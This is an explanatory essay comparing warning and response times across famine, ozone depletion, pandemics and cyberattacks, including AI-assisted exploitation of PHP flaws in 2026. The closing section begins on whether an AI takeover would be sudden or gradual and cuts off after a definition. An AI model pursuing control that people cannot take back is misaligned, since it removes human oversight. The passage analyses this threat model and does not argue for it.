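| August 2010 | FEWS NET warns that La Niña, a periodic cooling of the Pacific, will probably weaken the coming rains |
| October to December 2010 | The rains fail; the UN asks donors for about $530 million for Somalia for 2011 |
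| March 2011 | FEWS NET warns that famine is possible in parts of the south if the next rains also fail |
| May 2011 | The worst six months begin, with an average of about 30,000 excess deaths a month |
| 20 July 2011 | The UN declares famine in two areas of southern Somalia |
| August 2011 | Donations rise sharply, and the UN's appeal has doubled to about $1 billion |
| September 2011 | The famine now covers six areas |
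| February 2012 | The UN declares the famine over |

In a later study for FAO and FEWS NET, Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson estimated that about 258,000 more people died in Somalia between October 2010 and April 2012 than would have died otherwise. Around 133,000 of them were children under five. At 30,000 deaths a month, about 80,000 people died between the start of May 2011 and the declaration of famine on 20 July.

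The earlier warnings had given donors a chance to prevent the famine, but those who waited for the declaration were bound to be late. Under the international scale for food crises, analysts declare a famine only when hunger is already killing at least two people in every 10,000 each day, alongside extreme food shortages and widespread acute malnutrition.

Besides slow donors, aid agencies faced obstruction from al-Shabaab, the Islamist group that controlled much of the south, and the World Food Programme had suspended its work there in January 2010. American counter-terrorism law also made agencies afraid of prosecution if any aid reached the group, until the US government relaxed its rules in August 2011. Earlier funding might not have reached everyone. But agencies expanded cash and voucher programmes in the south later in 2011, while al-Shabaab still held much of it, so at least some of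 that help could probably have come sooner.

When the rains failed again in 2016, the response came earlier. FEWS NET warned of a possible famine in January 2017, donors gave large sums within a few months, and by mid-year agencies were providing food or cash to about three million people a month. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine later estimated about 45,000 excess deaths in 2017 and 2018, roughly a sixth of the earlier toll, and nobody declared a famine.

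Part of the difference came from better conditions for aid. Al-Shabaab held less territory, Somalia had a recognised federal government, and agencies could send money by mobile phone. Many officials also remembered the 2011 famine. The comparison shows that a long warning can lead to very different responses in the same country, but not how many lives the earlier funding saved.

### Why slow disasters get less attention

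Rob Bailey of Chatham House, a British think tank, has argued that governments often have political reasons to wait. If an early response succeeds, no famine happens, and critics can say the money was wasted. A government that responds late can show voters pictures of the food it delivered.

In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg examined about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002, their coverage on American television networks, and the US government's decisions to send relief. A food shortage had to kill nearly 40,000 times as many people as a volcanic eruption to have the same chance of appearing on the news.

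That alone doesn't show that coverage affects relief, since journalists and officials might both respond to something else about a disaster. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked at disasters that happened when other stories filled the news. Those that coincided with the Olympics, for example, were less likely to receive American relief. The Olympics don't change how badly victims need help, so they most plausibly reduced relief by reducing news coverage of the disasters. The data predate social media, so the size of the effect may have changed.

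Voters may also give politicians little reason to act early. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster spending in American counties with the results of presidential elections. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but not where it had spent more on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

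The result may reflect what voters can see rather than what they want. A family knows when it has received a relief cheque, but it can't easily tell that a flood would have been worse without a new drainage channel. Preparedness money also isn't distributed at random, and the counties that receive it may differ from others in ways that affect how they vote. Still, a politician who accepts Healy and Malhotra's interpretation has little electoral reason to act on a long warning.

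Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found in 2002 that Indian state governments distributed more food when production fell, and spent more on relief when floods damaged crops, in states where more people read newspapers and where elections were more competitive. Governments seem to respond less to slow disasters that news outlets ignore, but they can respond more when local papers report on hunger and readers can vote out the people responsible.

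### A slow threat met in time

Governments made good use of a much longer warning to protect the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The harm would build up over decades and would be slow to reverse, because the most common CFCs stay in the atmosphere for roughly 50 to 100 years.

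The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but world production continued. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. Two years later, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were the cause, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol. It required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence grew, governments brought forward the deadlines and agreed on a complete phase-out, which took effect in richer countries in 1996.

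Countries restricted CFCs too late to prevent the Antarctic ozone hole but early enough to prevent most of the harm. In a 2009 simulation by Paul Newman and colleagues, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065 if CFC production had kept growing. A UN-backed assessment published in 2023 projected that ozone would instead return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

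The ozone problem was easier to solve than many slow threats. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and were able to develop substitutes. American officials estimated that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more than giving up the gases would cost, so the United States had reason to act even if others did not. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them more reason to join. From the early 1990s, a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

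Somalia in 2011 had no comparable arrangement. The people in danger could not order a response, the governments that could pay for one lost little by waiting, and no treaty committed anyone to act when the rains failed. In both cases, the value of warning time depended on whether institutions gave someone the means and a reason to use it.

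## Epidemic growth and the time a response takes

During the worst six months of Somalia's famine, about 30,000 more people died each month than usual. An epidemic that nobody has slowed does not have a steady monthly toll, because each infected person infects others and every week of delay costs more than the last. If infections double every D days, a delay of d days has this effect:

infections after the delay = infections now × 2^(d/D)

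With a doubling time of three days, a week's delay multiplies infections by 2^(7/3), or about five. With a doubling time of seven days, it doubles them, and with one of 30 days, it adds only about 18 per cent.

Starting a measure late also makes the rest of the wave larger. If a measure halves new infections every ten days, an epidemic that is five times as large when the measure takes effect will stay five times as large, so five times as many people will catch the disease during the decline. This proportion no longer holds once many people are immune, because the virus has fewer people left to infect.

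### The week before England's lockdown

On 16 March 2020 the British government advised people to avoid social contact, and on 23 March it ordered them to stay at home. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, published in November 2025, concludes that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. Baroness Hallett, the inquiry's chair, gave the reduction as 48 per cent in her statement, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*.

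The formula predicts a larger reduction in deaths. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told the inquiry in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) that infections were doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March. At that rate, infections multiply by 3.2 to 3.7 in a week, so acting a week earlier should have prevented about 70 per cent of the deaths.

The inquiry's figure comes from a much more detailed model in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, including Ferguson, 2021). The researchers modelled care homes, hospitals and the wider community in seven regions, fitted the model to records of deaths, hospital admissions and tests, and then changed the date of the lockdown. In the model, starting a week earlier cut deaths in the first wave from 48,600 to 25,600 (95 per cent range 15,900 to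 38,400), and starting a week later raised them to 132,800. Extending the lockdown by two weeks would have saved only about 8,300 lives by December.

Care homes probably explain part of the gap between 48 and 70 per cent. They accounted for about 28 per cent of deaths, and Knock and colleagues estimated that the virus kept spreading faster inside them after the lockdown had slowed it elsewhere. In the extreme case where an earlier lockdown saved nobody in care homes but cut other deaths by a factor of 3.4, total deaths would have fallen by about half, close to the modelled result. Care homes must explain less of the gap than this case implies, since fewer infections outside would have meant fewer chances for the virus to get in.

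An earlier lockdown would also have left fewer people immune, so infections would have fallen a little more slowly afterwards, reducing the number of lives saved. Knock and colleagues warn that it could also have led to a larger second wave, and a count that stops on 1 July leaves out those deaths.

A third explanation, which depends on which measures are moved forward, doesn't fit what Ferguson says the model did. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths in England* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) found that confirmed cases grew about 21 per cent a day at first, but only 6 per cent after the voluntary measures of mid-March. Bringing forward the lockdown alone would therefore have removed a week of slow growth. If there were 100 new cases on 16 March and these growth rates applied at once, an immediate lockdown would have cut the wave from about 5,100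 cases to 3,000, or roughly 40 per cent. Arnold and colleagues moved both sets of measures forward by a week, which removed a week of fast growth, and found 74 per cent fewer cases and about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June.

The inquiry presented its estimate of 23,000 fewer deaths as the effect of an earlier lockdown. But Ferguson has since confirmed that the model also moved the voluntary measures earlier, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, a letter of February 2026. The regulator also objected to the executive summary's statement that modelling had "established" the reduction. The inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, conceded in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the word was too definitive, but pointed out that the main report says an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. He stood by the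 finding that it would have saved many thousands of lives.

Other critics doubt that the lockdown caused new infections to start falling. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, estimated when people were infected from the dates of hospital deaths and the known spread of times between infection and death. They found that new infections in England had peaked before 23 March. A survey that asked a random sample of people with antibodies when their symptoms had begun also put the peak before the lockdown.

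Wood and Wit argue that Knock and colleagues could not have detected a peak in infections before the lockdown, because their model let transmission change direction only at a few dates, mostly those of government decisions. Transmission should drop sharply after a lockdown and then partly recover, as infections die out in isolated households but continue among key workers. When Wood and Wit rebuilt the model with a more flexible transmission curve and reset several of its rates, infections in the model began to fall before the lockdown.

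UnHerd (2025) attacked the inquiry more broadly, citing a review that found that lockdowns cut Covid deaths by only about 3 per cent on average, and a study that found that excess deaths were no lower in countries that acted earlier. Comparisons between countries are weak evidence about the effect of acting earlier, because a calendar date doesn't show how far an epidemic had already spread, and governments with the worst outbreaks had the most reason to hurry.

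Wood and colleagues have the stronger case, but it is more about which measure worked than about how much harm the delay did. If infections were already falling by 23 March, the most likely reason is that people had changed their behaviour in the preceding days, and the same change a week earlier would have come when the epidemic was much smaller. Hallett herself says that if the restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might conceivably have been unnecessary. The 23,000 is best read as a rough estimate of the effect of acting a week earlier with a package of measures whose separate effects remain in dispute.

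### From the first cases to the first vaccines

A week was only a small part of the total response time. The table counts from the day Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

| Step | Date | Days from genome |
|---|---|---|
| WHO learns of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan | 31 December 2019 | –11 |
| Scientists publish the genome | 11 January 2020 | 0 |
| Moderna and US government scientists settle their vaccine's design | 13 January | 2 |
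| First volunteer receives that vaccine | 16 March | 65 |
| UK can process more than 6,000 tests a day | 20 March | 69 |
| UK government orders a lockdown | 23 March | 72 |
| First random survey of infections in the UK | 25 April | 105 |
| Pfizer and BioNTech begin their large trial | 27 July | 198 |
| UK authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 2 December | 326 |
| UK vaccinations begin | 8 December | 332 |

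Britain had working tests in January, when it confirmed its first cases, but by 11 March it could still process only 1,500 a day. The inquiry found that, as a result, ministers didn't realise how far the virus had spread. Wood and colleagues argue that a fraction of that capacity would have been enough for a useful random survey. Without one, officials had to infer the size of the epidemic from hospital patients, most of whom had caught the virus a week or more earlier.

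Scientific caution also took time. On 11 February, Ferguson's group published its first estimate of the share of infected people who would die. The government's modelling committee wanted comparable estimates from several groups, and did not include an estimate in its consensus statement until after 1 March. Waiting for a second opinion is normally good practice, but an epidemic that doubles every four days grows about 27-fold in the 19 days between those dates.

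Ferguson says that nobody formally compared the consequences of over-reacting with those of under-reacting. The government's main scientific advisory group adopted his team's estimate as a reasonable worst case, a type of scenario officials also use for the National Risk Register. He thinks the label may have encouraged ministers to move gradually, since people take a worst case to be unlikely almost by definition.

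Over-reacting would also have done harm. Wood and colleagues calculate that the British measures cost more than ten times as much per year of life saved as the health service usually accepts for a new drug, even on a generous estimate of the lives saved. They also warn that the economic damage may shorten lives for years. But their figure covers the whole British response, and much of the cost came from long restrictions. Arnold and colleagues estimated that starting a week earlier could have cut the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35, so acting sooner might have reduced the economic damage as well as the deaths.

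Vaccine design was the quickest step, taking two days because researchers had already spent years on related viruses and on the technology. About 80 per cent of the 326 days fell between the first volunteer and the British authorisation, while companies tested their vaccines and expanded production. Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, count 586 days to develop the vaccines and deliver them to a billion people.

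### A vaccine in 100 days

In 2021 the G7 governments backed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, is the main organisation behind the vaccine part of the plan. "Ready" means that regulators could give a first authorisation and factories could start large-scale production, not that most people would have had a dose.

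The plan is to do much of the work beforehand, because working faster would not be enough to fit the trials of 2020 into 100 days. This means developing prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause a pandemic, agreeing on trial designs with regulators, and keeping factories that can switch to a new product.

Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus disease, which is related to Ebola, on 30 January 2025. It was able to begin a vaccine trial four days later because researchers already had a candidate vaccine, doses in storage and a trial plan. They would have none of these for a virus from a family that nobody had studied. Finishing a trial is also much harder than starting one.

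The benefit of meeting the mission's 100-day target depends on the doubling time. The next table compares that target with the 326 days that the first Covid-19 vaccine took. It starts with 100 infections on the day scientists recognise the threat and assumes that nothing slows the spread.

| Doubling time | Infections after 100 days | Infections after 326 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Past 1 billion by day 70 | Past 1 billion by day 70 |
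| 7 days | 2 million | Past 1 billion by day 163 |
| 14 days | 14,000 | About 1 billion |
| 30 days | 1,000 | 190,000 |

The faster vaccine makes the most difference in the middle two rows. At a doubling time of three days both vaccines come too late to prevent a global epidemic, and at 30 days health workers might contain the outbreak without either. Late recognition would also cancel much of the faster vaccine's benefit. If 10,000 people already had the virus when scientists recognised it, an epidemic doubling every seven days would be 46 days further along.

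Real epidemics rarely keep the same doubling time, because people change their behaviour. On Arnold and colleagues' figures, England's voluntary measures lengthened the doubling time from about 3.6 days to 12. Over 100 days, that reduces the number of doublings from 27 to eight. A vaccine that would come too late in an unchecked epidemic could therefore still arrive in time if people had slowed the spread first.

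A 100-day vaccine would have been ready for authorisation on about 20 April 2020. That was four weeks after England's lockdown began and shortly after the first wave of deaths had peaked, so the vaccine would have saved few people that spring. It could have prevented many later deaths. By the end of 2022, doctors had recorded Covid-19 on 212,247 British death certificates, more than four times the modelled toll of England's first wave.

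Gopal and colleagues think that even the most ambitious vaccine targets are too slow for the worst pandemics. The US government aims to make vaccines widely available to residents within 130 days of sequencing a new pathogen. The Omicron variant infected about a quarter of North Americans and nearly half of Europeans within 100 days of being sequenced. Omicron's spread is a fair measure of how fast a respiratory virus can travel, but by late 2021 many people had stopped taking precautions, partly because vaccines had made infection less dangerous. They would probably have behaved differently if Omicron had killed one in ten of those it infected.

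### Wildfire and stealth pandemics

Gopal and colleagues describe two kinds of pandemic that could bring down a civilisation. In one, a "wildfire" pandemic, a visibly deadly disease spreads so easily that it reaches most essential workers even while everyone else stays at home. Once too many of the people who supply food, water, power and policing have died or refuse to work, others have to leave home to find supplies, spreading the disease further, and order breaks down. Fear alone could start this process, because workers may stay away even if their actual risk is low.

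Most reactive measures would fail against a wildfire pandemic. If the disease reaches most essential workers within 60 days of the first alarm and a vaccine takes 130 days to arrive, the response ratio is about 2.2. Ordinary high-grade masks would help, but Gopal and colleagues report that even when worn correctly they blocked only 79 to 90 per cent of coronavirus particles, which may not be enough for someone exposed every day. Gopal and colleagues want governments to give essential workers much better protective equipment, which would have to be in stock before the outbreak. Other people could then stay at home safely until there was enough equipment for everyone.

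In a "stealth" pandemic, the infection causes mild symptoms or none at first, spreads across the world within months and begins to disable or kill people years later. HIV has a similarly long delay but spreads far more slowly. Nobody has seen the kinds of pandemic that Gopal and colleagues describe at the scale they describe. They say present defences will "reliably fail" in these scenarios, which they chose for their severity. They consider natural versions unlikely and worry more about accidents and deliberate attacks.

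A single speed score would be badly misleading for the stealth pandemic. Its effects take years to arrive, so it would get a 1, the lowest rating on Curtis and Carey's scale. Yet the time in which a response could still work may be shorter than in a wildfire pandemic, or there may be none.

Suppose that by day 150 a silent infection has spread too widely to contain, that the first people fall seriously ill after three years, and that containing it takes 60 days from the first sign.

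- If nobody is looking for it, the first sign is the illness itself, and the chance to contain the infection passed more than two and a half years earlier.
- If routine monitoring finds it on day 60, there are 90 days left and the response ratio is 0.67.
- If monitoring finds it on day 120, only 30 days are left and the ratio is 2.

The point of no return for people already infected might come later, because doctors could still save them with a treatment that works before they fall ill. Finding the infection on day 60 would give researchers almost three years to develop that treatment before the first serious illness. Finding it on day 120 would give them nearly as long, even though containment would already have failed. A long delay before harm therefore helps only if someone knows the harm is coming.

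### Looking for pathogens nobody has seen before

Most disease surveillance looks for particular known pathogens or for patients with unusual symptoms, so it would miss a stealth infection. Pathogen-agnostic surveillance instead sequences all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or a nasal swab, which is called metagenomic sequencing. Computers then search the results for anything that resembles a dangerous pathogen, or for an unfamiliar sequence that becomes more common week after week.

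Several programmes already do this on a small scale. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, run by the American non-profit SecureBio, sequences sewage from US cities, mainly with the aim of detecting stealth pandemics reliably. In Britain, hospitals have used metagenomic tests on patients with severe respiratory infections, and in late 2024 the government announced plans to extend the service to as many as 30 sites. Hospital testing diagnoses patients faster and also warns the public, but it only finds infections that make people ill enough to go to hospital.

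This surveillance is less clearly useful for fast, visible outbreaks. If a disease quickly fills hospital beds with patients whose symptoms doctors don't recognise, someone will notice within weeks anyway. Suppose sequencing finds a new virus on day 12, but officials need ten more days to confirm that it is dangerous. If hospitals would have raised the alarm on day 20, the earlier signal gains no time. A signal from sewage is especially hard to confirm because it doesn't identify a patient, and it gives only a rough idea of how many people are infected.

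If officials act on earlier detection, even a few days gained can make a large difference. In an epidemic that doubles every three days, responding six days sooner means responding when there are a quarter as many infections. Each day gained matters most in the fastest epidemics, although these also leave the least room for earlier detection.

Cost is another objection. If one sequencing test cost $1,500, testing a random 1 per cent of the UK's population every day would cost about $370 billion a year, far more than the country's entire health budget. Pooling samples, testing sewage and concentrating on frequent travellers would be far cheaper, but a small or unrepresentative sample may miss an outbreak or require more work afterwards to confirm one. A fair comparison would also consider spending the same money on protective equipment or cleaner indoor air, which would help even if nobody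 detected the pathogen in time.

The case for early detection is much stronger for stealth pandemics, because without it the pathogen may spread unnoticed for years rather than a few extra days. But governments would have to act on sequencing data before anyone was seriously ill. Gopal and colleagues doubt that they would take costly measures when "only the scientific community is alarmed", so they want trusted experts ready to assess a threat and persuade people to respond. Covid-19 gives some support to their doubt. By the end of January 2020 scientists had the virus's genome, hospitals in Wuhan were full and WHO had declared an international emergency, yet the British government did not order a lockdown for another seven weeks.

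## Cyberattacks and the time it takes to defend

The Slammer worm, which spread across the internet on 25 January 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds, whereas even a very fast epidemic takes days to double. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without anyone's help, and Slammer did so through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that it infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

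The Slammer worm of January 2003 initially doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds, a rate that multiplies them by more than 130 in a minute. The Code Red worm of July 2001 took 37 minutes to double. Slammer's growth slowed after about three minutes, but only because its own traffic had filled many of the connections it needed. The attack began shortly after midnight on a Saturday, New York time. An engineer who took just half an hour to wake up, find the cause and block the traffic would have had a response ratio of at least 3, meaning that the response took at least three times as long as the worm's spread. *Inside the Slammer Worm* concludes that the human response was ineffective.

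Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier, in July 2002, but many administrators had not installed it. They had to install it by hand, and some put it off because they feared it would break a working database. Others didn't know they needed it, because the flawed software also came inside other companies' products.

Companies had about 185 days to install the patch before the Slammer attack, so Slammer was a fast threat only to those that waited for it to begin. A company that could patch all its machines in two weeks had a ratio of defense time to available time of about 0.08.

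### Four intervals

Four intervals now mostly determine whether defenders respond in time. Exploitation time runs from the disclosure of a flaw to the first attack that uses it, and patching time runs from disclosure until an organisation has installed the fix. Breakout time runs from when intruders enter a network until they reach a second machine, and dwell time runs from entry until someone detects them.

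Attackers often exploit a flaw before there is a patch to install. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) of Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, reports a mean time to exploit of about minus seven days, or seven days before the patch is released. A few flaws that spies had used secretly for months could pull this mean below zero even if most attacks came after the patch. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that in the year to June 2026, groups linked to China exploited critical flaws within 24 hours after someone published a working demonstration. CrowdStrike has also begun to count automated attacks, as SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) explains, so its totals are not comparable with those of earlier years.

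Patching takes much longer. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the median time to fix a flaw on this list completely rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of them in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before.

The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion anonymous repair records covering four years. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of only nine days from detecting one of these flaws to repairing it. The two medians probably differ because a company can repair most of its machines quickly and still need weeks for the last few. Four weeks after a flaw was added to CISA's list, 35 per cent of the affected installations in the Qualys data were still unrepaired, compared with 27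 per cent in 2024. Companies were repairing more than ever, but the number of installations needing repair had grown by 78 per cent in a year.

CrowdStrike reports that criminals who broke into a network in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine, down from about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest took 27 seconds. Mandiant reports that the median time between one group's break-in and its hand-off to a second group has fallen from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds. The hand-off is faster mainly because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so serious damage doesn't necessarily follow within 22 seconds.

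Detection is slow by comparison. In the targeted attacks that Mandiant (2026) investigated in 2025, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11, and in cases of espionage the median was 122 days. A company that catches an intruder within the hour has little reason to hire Mandiant, so the median for all break-ins is probably shorter.

All these companies, including Verizon, sell defences, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise how fast attackers are. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can close the gap, and Qualys sells tools for that. Verizon has the broadest sample, with more than 31,000 incidents from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces and insurers. However, its patching figures rely partly on Qualys's records.

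In June 2026 CISA ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws first, warning that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and the first attack (CISA, 2026). According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets four conditions: it affects a machine exposed to the internet, attackers can exploit it automatically, it gives them control of the system, and someone has already used it. They must also check whether an intruder has already got in. At one large agency, only 1 per cent of flaws met the three-day test, and 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be common and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

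The next table sets these times against each other.

| Response | Time it takes | Time available | Response ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch before the first attack on the average flaw | 43 days | None, since attacks start a week before the patch | Always too late |
| Patch every machine within a day of a public demonstration | 43 days | 1 day | 43 |
| Meet CISA's strictest deadline in the same situation | 3 days | 1 day | 3 |
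| Detect criminals before they reach a second machine | 14 days | 29 minutes | About 700 |

These ratios are rough because they combine means and medians from different groups of victims. They also exaggerate the danger to any one organisation. The first attack on a flaw may hit only a few targets, and other organisations may have weeks or months before anyone uses the flaw against them. If attackers targeted a company at a random time in the year after a patch was released, a company that took 43 days to install the patch would have about a 12 per cent chance of being attacked before installing it, while one that took three days would have a chance below 1 per cent.

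After reaching a second machine, intruders may still have to find valuable data or locate the backups before they can do irreversible damage. If that took them five days, a company that needed 14 days to notice them would have a ratio of 2.8 instead of 700. The company would still notice too late, but it could realistically hope to get the ratio below 1.

### What AI changed in 2026

Most of these measurements are from before AI had much effect. Verizon counted incidents up to the end of October 2025, and less than 2.5 per cent of the AI-assisted malware it recorded used uncommon techniques. Kutscher writes that most successful break-ins in 2025 still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

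A year later, AI helped expose two flaws in PHP, the software behind about 70 per cent of websites. The security journalist Zack Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers had noticed several PHP bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 Calif, a security start-up, used AI to develop working attacks. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* that one of OpenAI's models played a key part.

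Calif found the flaws in PHP in August and told PHP's maintainers, who prepared a patch in private. Krazit (2026) explains in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the companies involved wanted to reveal the flaws only when the patch was ready, because AI models can now produce a working attack so quickly. Defenders had a head start on attackers as long as the flaws stayed secret.

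Details of the bug leaked online before the patch was released (Booth, 2026, *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster*). The first attempted attacks came on 17 October, four days before the patch, and mass activity began shortly after its release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. Yet German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Some later did, but *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026) describes no wave of break-ins.

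Attackers began trying to exploit the flaws before anyone could install the patch. The flaws turned out to be hard to exploit, however, and many operators took their sites offline until they had patched them. The response ratio alone would have suggested a disaster, but a late patch is not enough for a catastrophe if the attack often fails or defenders have another way to block it.

AI also helps with repairs. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that defenders used it to test their fixes. But people still have to check what AI finds, and the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes flaw-reporting programmes that closed because they could not keep up with the reports. A patch can also help attackers, who use AI to compare the old and new code and work out what the flaw was. The cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos told the Associated Press that AI is still better at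 exploiting bugs than at fixing them.

Even if AI became equally good at attack and defense, attackers could gain more at first. An attacker can use a new method as soon as it works, whereas a company has to test a patch, get approval and find a time to restart its systems. Those steps would remain even if AI wrote every patch instantly, and they probably account for much of the 43 days. Defenders' main advantage is that they can search their own software before anyone else does. In the PHP case, defenders found the flaws first, but many servers still ran outdated versions when the attacks began.

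### The cost of hurried patching

Reducing those 43 days is risky, because a patch can break the system it is meant to protect. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), describes a series of failures in November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services went down on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide halt in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had a software bug on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages the next day.

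The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused any of them. In a separate incident, hackers breached an unclassified CIA system. Microsoft traced its failure to a defect in a network fix that it had started installing in the summer, and said that AI was not the cause. It did not say what the fix was for.

The NSA outage is the only one that an official has linked to hurried patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart after the agency patched them in response to the PHP alert, but the NSA described the work as scheduled routine maintenance. The Associated Press also reports limited outages and delays elsewhere from the PHP repairs. November's failures are therefore weak evidence that faster patching is making the internet less reliable, but the NSA case shows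 how a defence can cause an outage without any attacker.

Whether a company should patch at once or test first depends on the daily chance of an attack. Suppose that installing a patch untested carries a 2 per cent chance of an outage costing $1 million, an expected cost of $20,000. Testing would take five days and remove that risk. If the chance of a $10 million attack is 0.1 per cent a day, waiting five days has an expected cost of $50,000, so the company should patch at once. If the chance is 0.02 per cent a day, waiting costs only $10,000 and testing is better. The two options are equal at 0.04 per cent. CISA's directive follows similar reasoning, requiring a few flaws to be fixed very quickly and letting most of the others wait.

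Updating quickly is riskier when many organisations install the same update at the same time. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. For a widely used product, releasing an update in stages can be worth the delay, since a serious mistake will show up on the first few thousand machines before it reaches the rest.

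### When a fast attack would be catastrophic

The Slammer worm left almost no chance of a timely response, but its severity before response was low, so it was not a catastrophe. Airlines cancelled flights and some cash machines stopped working, but the worm carried no code to destroy data. Restarting a computer removed it, and administrators could then install the patch and reconnect.

Victims usually also recover from more harmful attacks, though with greater losses. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, was involved in 48 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's data, and 69 per cent of its victims did not pay. This suggests that many had another way to restore their systems, although some may have accepted the loss. Some of the harm, however, is permanent. Nobody can make stolen medical records secret again, and a hospital that gets its computers back after a week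 can't undo the harm to patients who missed urgent treatment.

Recovery may also be getting harder. Mandiant found that ransomware groups in 2025 increasingly attacked backups and the systems that control logins, leaving victims to pay the ransom or rebuild. These attacks add more to severity than a shorter breakout time does, because victims without backups may never get their files back.

Shared software makes a fast attack more dangerous because one flaw can expose many organisations. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware, which spread from a Ukrainian accounting program, caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall some 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days. Only one copy of a crucial part of its network survived, because a power cut in Ghana had happened to disconnect the machine holding it before the malware arrived.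 NotPetya spread quickly, but Maersk came close to a much longer shutdown mainly because all the copies depended on the same network.

Physical damage would lengthen recovery even if every file survived. Engineers can restore a control system from a backup, but a large power transformer may take more than a year to replace. Code can destroy equipment, as the Stuxnet malware did when it damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site around 2010. But that case doesn't establish that attackers could do so across a whole country, where equipment differs from site to site and often has separate mechanical protection.

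If many organisations' systems failed at once, there would be too few specialists to help them all recover promptly. Suppose that 100 specialist teams can each rebuild one organisation's systems in ten days. Recovery from an attack on 50 organisations would take ten days, but recovery from an attack on 5,000 would take 500. Some victims would also depend on one another, since telephone networks need electricity and power companies need telephones to coordinate repairs. An otherwise sound recovery plan could fail because it assumed that other organisations would still be working.

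An attack on that scale might have to begin slowly. Intruders could spend months or years gaining access to many networks and then disrupt them all within minutes. American agencies reported in February 2024 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. As with a stealth pandemic, early detection would matter far more than a quick reaction at the end. Mandiant describes one espionage tool that stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their network records after 90 days, so those that found such an intruder might not be able to tell how it had entered or what else it had reached.

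## Whether an AI takeover would be sudden or gradual

Hackers who spent years getting into a country's networks and then shut them down within minutes would be slow by one measure and fast by another. The same is true of an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain so much control over the world that people can't take it back. Those who disagree about whether a takeover would be sudden or gradual often have different speeds in mind:

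- Capability growth is how quickly AI systems get better at what they do.
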